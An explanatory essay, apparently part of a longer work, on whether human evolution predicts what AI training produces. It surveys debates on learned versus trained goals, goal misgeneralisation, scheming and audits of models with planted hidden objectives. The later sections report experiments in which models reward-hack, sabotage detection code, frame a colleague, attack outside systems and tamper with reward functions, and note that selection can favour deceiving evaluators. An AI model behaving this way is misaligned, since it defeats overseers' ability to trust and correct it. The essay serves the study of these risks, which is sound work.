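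John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. It can now ask why it should join the hunt, and the fact that wolves need to hunt together does not settle the matter, because this wolf may be able to eat without helping. Foot could reply that a reasoning wolf would have a different way of life, in which giving and weighing reasons is central. That reply also explains why her theory does not condemn the monk. But judging him then depends mostly on whether his reasons are good, and assessing them requires looking at what he believes, whom he has promised to help and what he is giving up.

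## Human evolution as evidence about what AI training produces

According to Symons, people could fall short of a standard of maximum fitness only if a designer had made them and wanted them to meet it. AI systems do have designers who want something from them. Most current systems are artificial neural networks. Training runs the network on a huge number of examples, scores the results and adjusts the network's weights to improve the score. The score is the training objective, and what the trained system actually steers toward is its learned goal. Developers cannot write a goal directly into billions of weights, so some researchers have looked to human evolution for evidence of how closely a learned goal is likely to match the training objective.

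### Separate wants and children without DNA

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book which argues that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. For millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as good food, sex and friends.
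3. Those wants led to reproduction in ancestral conditions but came apart from it when people invented contraception.
4. So training an AI system on an objective need not make that objective its goal, and the difference may not show until the system can do new things.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, in the book's online supplement, explains the second step. Ancestors who doggedly pursued a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who lazed around. A mind that wanted descendants above all else could have pursued meals for that reason alone, but a separate desire for meals also worked, and people inherited that desire. This explanation applies the view of organisms as adaptation executers to machines.

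*A lot of people want kids*, another page of the supplement, answers the objection in its title with a thought experiment. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, making the child immune to every illness and extending its healthy life without changing its personality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that some parents would refuse at first, but that nearly everyone would choose the treatment once it was cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families but do not care about propagating DNA.

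This is a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist, and it doesn't specify whether the new machinery would preserve the information in the child's DNA. Selection acts on heritable traits, however an organism stores them. If it simply favoured copies of the molecule, one might expect cells to carry dozens of spare genomes, since DNA takes few resources to make, but human red blood cells discard theirs altogether. If the new machinery held the same information as the child's DNA and passed it on to the grandchildren, the parents' gene variants would keep spreading in another form. Choosing the treatment would show that the parents were indifferent to this spread only if they knew that their grandchildren would inherit nothing from them.

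People's willingness to adopt supports the conclusion better, because it shows that wanting a child and wanting to spread one's genes are different goals. It doesn't show how many people would give up genetic descendants for a healthier child.

Soares had earlier made his readers other offers, asking whether they would trade their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a module that better did the job this enjoyment evolved to do, or agree to die if something used their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. He expected them to refuse, as most people surely would. He conceded that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness much, because selection would probably have found it already, but he thought that being human still feels nothing like being a fitness maximiser.

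### Whether humans count as a success

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, denies that evolution is an example of failed alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that only the score matters, which is something like the number of copies of human genes. There are more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, a ratio of over 10,000 to one.

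Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that died out. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation. Cannell also notes that people could not have observed a history in which their own ancestors died out.

A commenter on Cannell's post objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether the population grows or shrinks. Suppose each animal leaves one offspring, and a new gene lets its carriers leave 10 per cent more than their neighbours. The gene also damages the habitat, so as it spreads, the number of offspring each animal leaves falls by up to 20 per cent. Carriers still leave more offspring than non-carriers at every stage, so eventually all the animals have the gene. Each then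 leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks towards extinction.

Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, which would eventually remove such a gene. Another commenter pointed out that if success is measured only by a gene's share of the population, a gene that became universal while reducing the population from a million animals to ten would count as a complete success. Cannell's opponents answered that most selection happens within populations. They also objected that declaring an extreme outcome to have been the target after it happens rules out misalignment by definition.

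The objection is right about the biology. Genes in one population compete for shares that always add up to 100 per cent, so eight billion people are no more successful by this measure than one billion. Cannell, however, was asking whether the outcome is a disaster. In his comparison, human extinction caused by AI corresponds to a human lineage dying out because its members became too intelligent to reproduce, and that has not happened. Minds with mixed motives can evidently produce results that look good by a simple count of people for thousands of years. But reliable contraception has been widely available for only a few decades, and fertility in most rich countries is already below replacement.

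Someone also asked him to imagine a single superintelligent AI whose concern for human welfare was drawn at random from the levels of concern people have for maximising their direct descendants. He agreed that this would not be a success, but he expects many AI systems to share power. Each would care about people at least slightly, and their other aims would pull in different directions, so the small shared concern would dominate. This works only if the other aims differ. Copies of one model, or models that different companies train in similar ways, might all depart from human wishes in the same direction.

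### Fitness as a measure

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, objected that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never itself a target. In English cities, soot made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common. When the air got cleaner, pale moths returned. Calling both changes "optimising for fitness" hides the fact that selection favoured opposite colours at different times.

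He also imagined someone breeding moths for paleness. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 120 of the 200 copies of a colour gene are the pale version and 80 the dark. She breeds all the moths with two pale copies but only some of the others. If every moth she picks contributes 100 copies to the next generation, that generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale version's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. These figures describe how strongly she favours paleness, but she is breeding for pale moths and may never have heard of fitness.

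Sotala reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky and Soares. Selection favoured caring about offspring, wanting sex and enjoying status, and people still care about all of these. People also had ways to limit their families long before modern contraception, including infanticide, so he thinks behaviour has changed less than it seems. (A commenter objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since pregnancy is dangerous and physically demanding.) On Sotala's view, an AI system trained consistently to care about people might keep caring about them as it became more capable.

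Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He suspects that a powerful AI would see human wishes as too muddled to count as clear goals, much as we see the "wishes" of evolution. Others answered Sotala that the argument doesn't depend on a fixed target, only on people having abstract motives that produce new behaviour in new circumstances. Curiosity and the fear of death, for example, existed long before they led anyone to eradicate smallpox. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood and cheered the eradication of smallpox.

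Sotala is right that fitness was not a target, but his optimistic lesson depends on how we describe what selection favoured. "Caring about offspring" fits human history, but so does "enjoying sex, liking babies and becoming attached to the child one looks after". The two descriptions predicted much the same behaviour until people could have sex without having babies. Similarly, a company that trains a system by rewarding answers people rate highly could say it is selecting for helpfulness, or for whatever makes people give high ratings. If the ratings are usually accurate, both descriptions fit the training equally well. The record of rewarded answers does not show whether the system will pursue helpfulness or high ratings when the two conflict.

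Another critic argued in January 2026 that most people are reasonably well aligned with evolution even by the ordinary standard, because they want there to be future people who resemble them. The critic also suggested, while accepting that this was speculative, that if humans had a stronger urge to reproduce, they might have had less time to maintain communities and invent things, and there might be fewer people today. This suggestion concerns total numbers, so it has the same problem as Cannell's count.

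Soares answers by separating two claims. The first is that people do not maximise their inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. He thinks nobody should dispute this, and the fact that most people want children doesn't contradict it. For example, a man may want and have two children without fathering the 200 more he could have through sperm banks. The second claim, which Soares admits is more controversial, is that the future would go badly if AI systems cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. He argues that small differences between two aims can become large when something very powerful pursues one of them, because the best outcome for that aim may be worthless for the other.

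Human evolution supports the first claim well but the second less well. Whether a partial match ends in disaster depends on how much power the system has and whether anyone can correct it, and we can't determine either of these for AI from human evolution.

### Two ways to match evolution with AI development

In the argument so far, evolution corresponds to the training process and the human brain to the trained model. Byrnes, who divided the brain into learning and steering parts, prefers to compare the genome to the code that researchers write before training begins. Training then corresponds to learning within a person's lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the research field, where researchers try many designs and keep the ones that work. Cannell also compares evolution to the AI industry as a whole.

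| In the human case | If evolution is training | If evolution is the research field |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The process that adjusts the weights | Researchers trying designs and keeping some |
| Inclusive fitness | The training objective | What makes developers keep a design |
| Genome | The trained weights | The code, including the learning rule and the reward |
| Inherited rewards, such as sweetness | Part of what the model learned to want | The training objective |
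| Learning in one lifetime | Whatever happens after training | The training run |
| An adult's goals | The model's goals in use | The learned goals |

If evolution is treated as the equivalent of AI training, its objective favoured people who got enough energy. The result was people who like sweetness and buy diet drinks, which taste sweet but supply little or no energy. On this view, training gives a system a preference for something that merely correlated with the objective.

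If evolution corresponds to the AI research field, the human taste for sweetness involves two gaps. The first is between energy and the reward for sweetness, and it resembles a developer's mistake in choosing what to reward. The second is between that reward and what a person comes to want. A child who likes cake may come to love the bakery and its street, and as an adult may also decide to give up sugar. People's goals are somewhat related to their inherited rewards, since most people like good food and company, but they don't simply pursue whatever would produce the most reward. Many people take care never to try heroin, even though they know it would be intensely pleasurable.

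Under the research-field comparison, the contrast between fitness and what humans want no longer measures how badly training works. Selection had to influence adults' goals through a genome fixed at conception, and could not control what each child would see or hear. A developer in the same position could choose a network's structure and learning rule but not its training data. Real developers choose the data as well, and can stop a training run to change the reward. Selection's failure to give every person the abstract goal of spreading genes is therefore not very surprising, and is weak evidence that developers will fail too.

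Evolution and training also gain information differently. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, observes that an organism that fails to reproduce contributes only its absence. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and even a poor intermediate version provides information about which way to adjust them next. This should make training much better than evolution at improving the score. But the learned goal may still not be the one the developers intended, since several goals may produce the same high score.

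Evolution seems to resemble AI training in that both change a system by keeping what produces good results, without anyone having to understand what is inside. Lifetime learning does this too, and its mechanism is closer to that of AI training, because experience repeatedly adjusts the connections in a single brain. But a child learns from rewards that the genome supplies and from parents who have their own goals, whereas most language models begin by learning to predict huge amounts of human writing. Neither comparison is close enough to yield a probability for what AI training will produce.

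In 2022, Soares used the name "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse: An opinionated review* (2025), Byrnes pointed out that people got from stone tools to modern science by producing ideas, testing them and building on the ones that worked, with hardly any help from new genes. People therefore faced options that no ancestor had faced, with inherited rewards that had hardly changed. On his account, the worry applies mainly to future systems that learn in this open-ended way by themselves, and less to a model that stops learning when its training ends.

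Whichever comparison one uses, a process that keeps whatever gets good results can produce a mind whose goals differ from the standard used to judge those results, and the difference can stay hidden until the mind has options it lacked while the process was shaping it. Both happened in human evolution. Neither comparison shows how large the difference will be in an AI system, that it will be catastrophic, or that good training cannot reduce it.

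### Selection among AI systems

Some researchers make the separate claim that AI systems will themselves evolve by natural selection and become selfish as a result. This would happen among many systems over many generations, so a system with harmless goals might have descendants with worse ones.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will favour AI systems that look after themselves and seek power. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets these conditions because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful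 ones. In animals, helping others evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchange, and Hendrycks doubts that these will hold between people and AI systems far superior to them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but say these are only a minimum. In the standard biological case, most variation is random and small, and animals inherit from one or two parents. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from rival systems. Drexler contrasts this borrowing with biology, where bats will never share the wings that birds evolved.

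Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. As an article on Human Progress explains, an animal is domesticated when people control its breeding. Breeders usually don't let a dog reproduce if it has attacked someone, so competition among dogs has tended to favour gentleness towards people. Some breeders have instead bred dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. Selection can therefore be intense without producing selfishness, because the outcome depends on what determines which animals breed.

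Drexler makes a similar comparison and notes that a system's own survival is not part of its training objective. He expects systems that do what people ask and have no basic drive to preserve themselves, but he lists ways they could still acquire self-preserving behaviour, including imitation of human writing and economic pressure. He worries most that selection will favour systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media feeds do.

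In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and says that the "goals" of AI systems are not goals in the sense in which animals have them. He contrasts an evolved creature's drives, which persist across situations and serve its survival, with the narrow targets of a digital system. But animals can also have narrow, learned goals. A rat that stops pressing a lever when its food becomes unpleasant has a represented goal, and the test does not require that goal to serve the rat's survival. The lack of an evolved survival drive is a reason to doubt that an AI system is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it is not evidence that the system has no goals. A system without such a drive can still do damage in pursuit of an assigned task.

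Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 that domestication may not last. Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. They warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour systems that escape it. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* compares this process to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves, and he and Friederich had already agreed that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction.

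*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with variations that its descendants inherit. The model depends on its surroundings for computing and training, much as a virus depends on a cell to reproduce. A lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving, because selection has no new variation to act on.

### When selection favours helpful systems

Researchers have recently built mathematical models to work out when selection among AI systems would favour behaviour that benefits people. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, assumes that AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each successor gets, and treats that amount as the system's fitness. Average fitness need not rise in this model, since every system could design a worse one. But it approaches the highest reachable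 value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

If people judge systems partly by impressions, a system can gain fitness by deceiving them. Suppose one system earns 8 points for real ability, while another earns 6 for ability and 3 for making its work look better than it is. The second system, with 9 points, gets more computing power and leaves more successors. Harris shows that when ability and deception both add to fitness, selection favours both. He suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human opinion. This would help only if the tests measured what people care about and systems could not tamper with them. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment to how people behave.

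*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which only the combination of better evaluators and changing tests improved performance, reduced deceptive beliefs and increased the systems' real value at the same time.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, consider AI systems that depend on people for repairs. Copies of one system share weights and equipment, so a single failure can disable them all. Each copy either spends some of its resources helping people or spends them all on making more copies. After a failure, people try to restore the copies that helped. Helping therefore works like insurance, because it uses resources in ordinary times but protects the lineage when a failure affects every copy.

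If repairs are the only thing people offer, the share of helpful actions that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, and c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. The chance that people restore a helpful copy is s, and the chance that they restore an unhelpful one is 1 − s. The AI's ability to repair itself, relative to people's ability to repair it, is h. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

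| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI's relative ability to repair itself (h) | Helpful share (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Selection stops favouring help once people make too many mistakes about which copies helped, or once the AI can do a modest share of its own repairs. People can do better by also rewarding helpful copies in ordinary times. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal output, selection favours helping all the time when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy of the rewards and c is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the rewards in place of relatedness. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, a service that uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources needs a reward of at least 12.5 per cent of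 its normal output.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, including how long a generation of AI lasts. People may also become less accurate at telling helpful copies from unhelpful ones, because doing so takes effort and those who leave it to others still share the benefits. Lo and Zhao find that penalties for unhelpful behaviour work only within a range, since weak ones have no effect and very strong ones can favour systems that look helpful or evade inspection. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

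In the model, helpfulness spreads because helpful copies get repaired, just as a taste for sugar spread because those who had it were better fed. This doesn't require an AI system to care about people. A lineage that became helpful in this way might represent helping people as a goal, or it might only respond to cues that used to come before a repair.

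## Reading an AI system's goals from its design

In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI systems spread whether they represent helping as a goal or only respond to cues. Whether a system's design shows which is true of it depends on what "design" means. People use the word for what the developers wrote down, the structure of the network, the score that training improves and the weights that training produces. Each of these supports different conclusions about what the system will steer toward.

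### Four meanings of "design"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several ways of predicting what a complicated thing will do. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. For example, people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent and works out what it would do if it acted sensibly on certain beliefs and desires. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Its opponent cannot follow its calculations, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win.

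The design stance works for the clock because engineers chose each part for its effect. The developers of a neural network choose its training conditions, but not its weights.

| Meaning of "design" | What it tells us about learned goals |
|---|---|
| The developers' written intention | What they hoped for, and which behaviour they would call wrong |
| The architecture: how the network's parts connect, and what it can take in, store and do | Which goals the system is unable to pursue |
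| The training objective, together with the training tasks | Which goals would have scored badly in training, and so are unlikely |
| The trained weights | In principle, how the system would behave in any situation, though researchers can interpret only some of what they contain |

Designers can misstate their intention in the reward function, before training starts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will bring it about. A bank that wants to solve its customers' problems might reward a system for short conversations, because a conversation ends once the problem is solved. The system could then learn to make customers leave without solving their problems.

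Written descriptions can directly affect a language model trained on them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. They found that training on documents that discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often. A statement of the developers' intentions might work in the same way, but only as one influence among many.

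An AI system's architecture mostly limits which goals the system can have. For example, a simple feedforward network keeps no record of earlier moments, so it cannot pursue a goal that depends on remembering something no longer in view. It could still have many other goals.

### Training objectives and learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave the best-known account of the distinction between a training objective and a learned goal. It dealt with networks that learn to search through possible actions and choose among them by some criterion of their own. The paper called this criterion the mesa-objective, and the one used in training the base objective. The base objective may not capture what developers want, and the mesa-objective may not match the base objective. Later researchers pointed out that a network can steer toward the wrong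 thing even without an internal search.

Alex Turner, who doubted that genes could attach fear to the concept of death, made a related argument in 2022 about reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that textbooks confuse the effect of reward with the system's goal when they describe the system as trying to maximise its reward, as they often do.

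Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, those presses still haven't strengthened any tendency to seek the button. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in every task, training favours reaching red things as much as getting reward.

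His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A robot that cares about rubbish would choose to complete the task without reward.

Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen still replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner has since withdrawn one of his reasons. He had assumed that a system would have no information about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

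### Moving the coin

The standard demonstration that a learned goal can differ from a correct training objective uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall.

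An agent would win these levels whether it had learned to reach the coin or to go right. The researchers couldn't tell which it had learned from its wins, however many there were, so they had to change the game.

| Level | "Reach the coin" predicts | "Reach the end wall" predicts | "Go right" predicts | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
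| Coin in a random place | Turns aside for the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Depends on where the coin is | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through all 114 times it reached the wall |

The agent still played well, but it was no longer playing for the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the training objective. The developers had rewarded the right thing, but in the levels they used, it always occurred together with a simpler substitute.

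A success rate can easily hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another experiment, in which an agent trained with the coin always at the right got it in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A program that randomly alternated between running right, jumping right and dropping right got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because coins were often in its way. The trained agent would run straight past a coin, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

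Looking inside the network does not necessarily reveal a single goal either. The agents in the first study had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Yet the part that chose actions kept the agent moving through the wall.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that only goes right still reaches about 55 per cent of these misplaced coins by chance, it loses only 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 per cent of the points available. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

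Sometimes the training objective doesn't favour one possible goal over another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training was consistent with developers who wanted it to seek lines and with developers who wanted it to seek yellow things. Something about how the network learns made colour matter more than shape.

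It is less clear whether "go right" is a represented goal or something more like a trigger. The distinction would not matter much to Dennett, who thought that a system has a desire if attributing that desire reliably predicts what it does. The stricter definition requires the agent to represent some state of affairs and find another way to reach it when blocked. One could test this with a level where the only way right starts by going left.

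Langosco and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness in a simpler game, where an agent moved around a grid to reach a particular square. They compared how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule about which way to move from each position. One agent reliably went to where the target used to be, and its path was millions of times more probable on the first hypothesis. Another had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the calculation gave it only about a 7 per cent chance of being goal-directed. The method therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of ability, but it requires a list of possible goals and becomes unworkable in complicated settings.

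### Why good training results fit many goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, describes how the same problem could arise in much more capable systems. He distinguishes several kinds of system that could all do well in training. For example, four programming assistants could all get top marks while having different goals. The first aims to write working code. The second aims to make tests pass, which in training always meant that the code worked. The third understands that it is being graded and aims for a high grade. The fourth has some other goal, and does well because it expects good results to help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls the fourth kind a schemer.

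He thinks schemers are a serious possibility because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to perform well, whereas only a few goals lead to good performance directly. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that is trained by ordinary methods, is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation.

Carlsmith himself gives reasons to doubt this argument. Besides doing the task, a schemer has to work out why doing it well serves its real aim, and that reasoning may lower its score. Before a system understands that it is in training, such a goal lowers its score whenever it leads the system away from the task. Doing well also might not protect the schemer's goal, since training would keep changing the weights. The number of goals that fit the results is therefore a poor guide to which one training will produce.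 Many goals fitted the CoinRun results too, and the agent ended up with one that was easy to learn.

### Models with a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could detect a goal that a language model had learned. They trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

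In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 47 of these biases. The resulting model also exploited the other five.

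This resembles the behaviour of the rats that pressed less for a food they had come to dislike. The model had learned from text that reward models favour certain features, and had separately learned to produce features they favour. It combined the two in cases where it had not been trained to do so. That is better evidence of a general objective than even many film recommendations, which could each be a separate habit.

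The training method also mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to push the model toward the same behaviour. Only training on pairs of better and worse answers produced something like an objective, in that the model extended the behaviour to the biases they had left out. It did not do this when they just had it imitate high-scoring answers.

The researchers also examined the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into components that people can sometimes interpret. One component was active when the model added a film recommendation, put a country's population in brackets or used needless decimal places, and also when it processed the documents describing the biases. This suggests that these different behaviours share a mechanism, although the component also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. A stronger test would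 be to suppress the component and see whether all these behaviours stopped together.

Automated investigators do worse than the human teams did. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent with several tools found the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the figure to 42 per cent.

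Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests in *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to admit it, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

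It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the network's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were less thoroughly trained against confessing, but made little difference on models that had learned from examples. One technique, which altered the model's internal activity to try to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

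Having a system's weights is therefore far from enough to read a goal in them. In all these studies, the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could tell when an investigator was right. Nobody could check the answer that way for a goal that formed by accident, and such a goal might be less clear-cut.

### How far learned cheating spreads

Researchers can use reward hacking to study goals that nobody deliberately gave a model. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks. They told the model about some ways to cheat, through extra training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where those methods worked.

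After the model learned to cheat, it behaved badly in tests that had little to do with the tasks it had cheated on, for example by cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. But when the training instructions allowed cheating, the model kept cheating and mostly did not behave badly in other ways. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned.

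Other groups have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK's AI Security Institute with four publicly available models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models learned to cheat in most runs. In the four runs where the model learned from documents alone, the average rate of bad behaviour across six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Much of this came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. In two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the same small model framed the colleague 65 and 39 per cent of the time.

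Golechha and colleagues found that in two of the four models, reading the documents about cheating increased bad behaviour before any reinforcement learning. Some of what looks like an effect of reward may therefore come from what a model has read.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) used no such documents. They trained two models on a varied set of programming tasks and let them discover how to cheat. The models cheated often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other bad behaviour. Both were capable of it, since they became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour instead.

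Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. A general drive should have improved the models' scores wherever cheating was possible. Instead, the models did best in situations like those in training, and elsewhere they often tried one idea and stopped. In a maze task, they seldom examined the scoring, though they could exploit it when they did. The researchers acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced something more general.

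A larger experiment at Anthropic produced a more general result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, on 80 environments where they knew cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to get the answers. In one simulation it did this after describing the systems as real, so it doesn't seem to have mistaken them for part of the exercise. The starting version of the model never made such an attack.

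The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving could not improve its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or seeking reward beyond the current task. They classify it as Carlsmith's third kind of system, one that aims for the grade.

This result counts against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning would not by itself turn a system into a reward optimizer. In a later essay, Turner distinguished reward optimisation from finding unintended ways to complete a task, which he agreed was common. He cited an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The newer model was also willing to tamper with its reward function. But Turner would accept that he was wrong only if a system chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied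 settings and tried to influence the reward itself. Qi and colleagues also chose environments because they were easy to exploit, although they consider the result a plausible guide to what happens when developers make little effort to prevent cheating.

It can be hard to tell what an AI system ultimately wants. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and adjusting behaviour to what the system believes the grader rewards. The definition deliberately covers both systems that value approval for its own sake and systems that use it to protect another aim. Turner similarly argues that when a model writes that it wants a high reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating something it read about AI.

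### Narrow goals and long actions

Boudry denies that AI systems have goals the way animals do, and says that present systems only appear to deceive. In his view, deceiving someone requires an interest of one's own, and nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether people believe it. A chatbot that professes love likewise only appears to have romantic feelings. A system does nothing when nobody is using it, and Boudry also notes that many AI products combine dozens of specialised models that run briefly and stop, which leaves no lasting individual that could have a goal.

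The evidence partly supports this. The model Qi and colleagues trained seems to have had a goal that depended heavily on context, and they looked for self-preservation and found none. Yudelson and Ivanov's models had even narrower habits. It would be a mistake to assume that either kind of system had a hidden long-term plan.

But a system can do many different things to achieve a goal that applies only in narrow circumstances. In one simulated test, the Anthropic model took a long series of harmful actions for the sake of a score. A commenter on Boudry's essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals for much longer than they did a year ago. The kind of test that revealed the rats' goals does not require a system to have interests of its own.

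### Telling a fault from a learned goal

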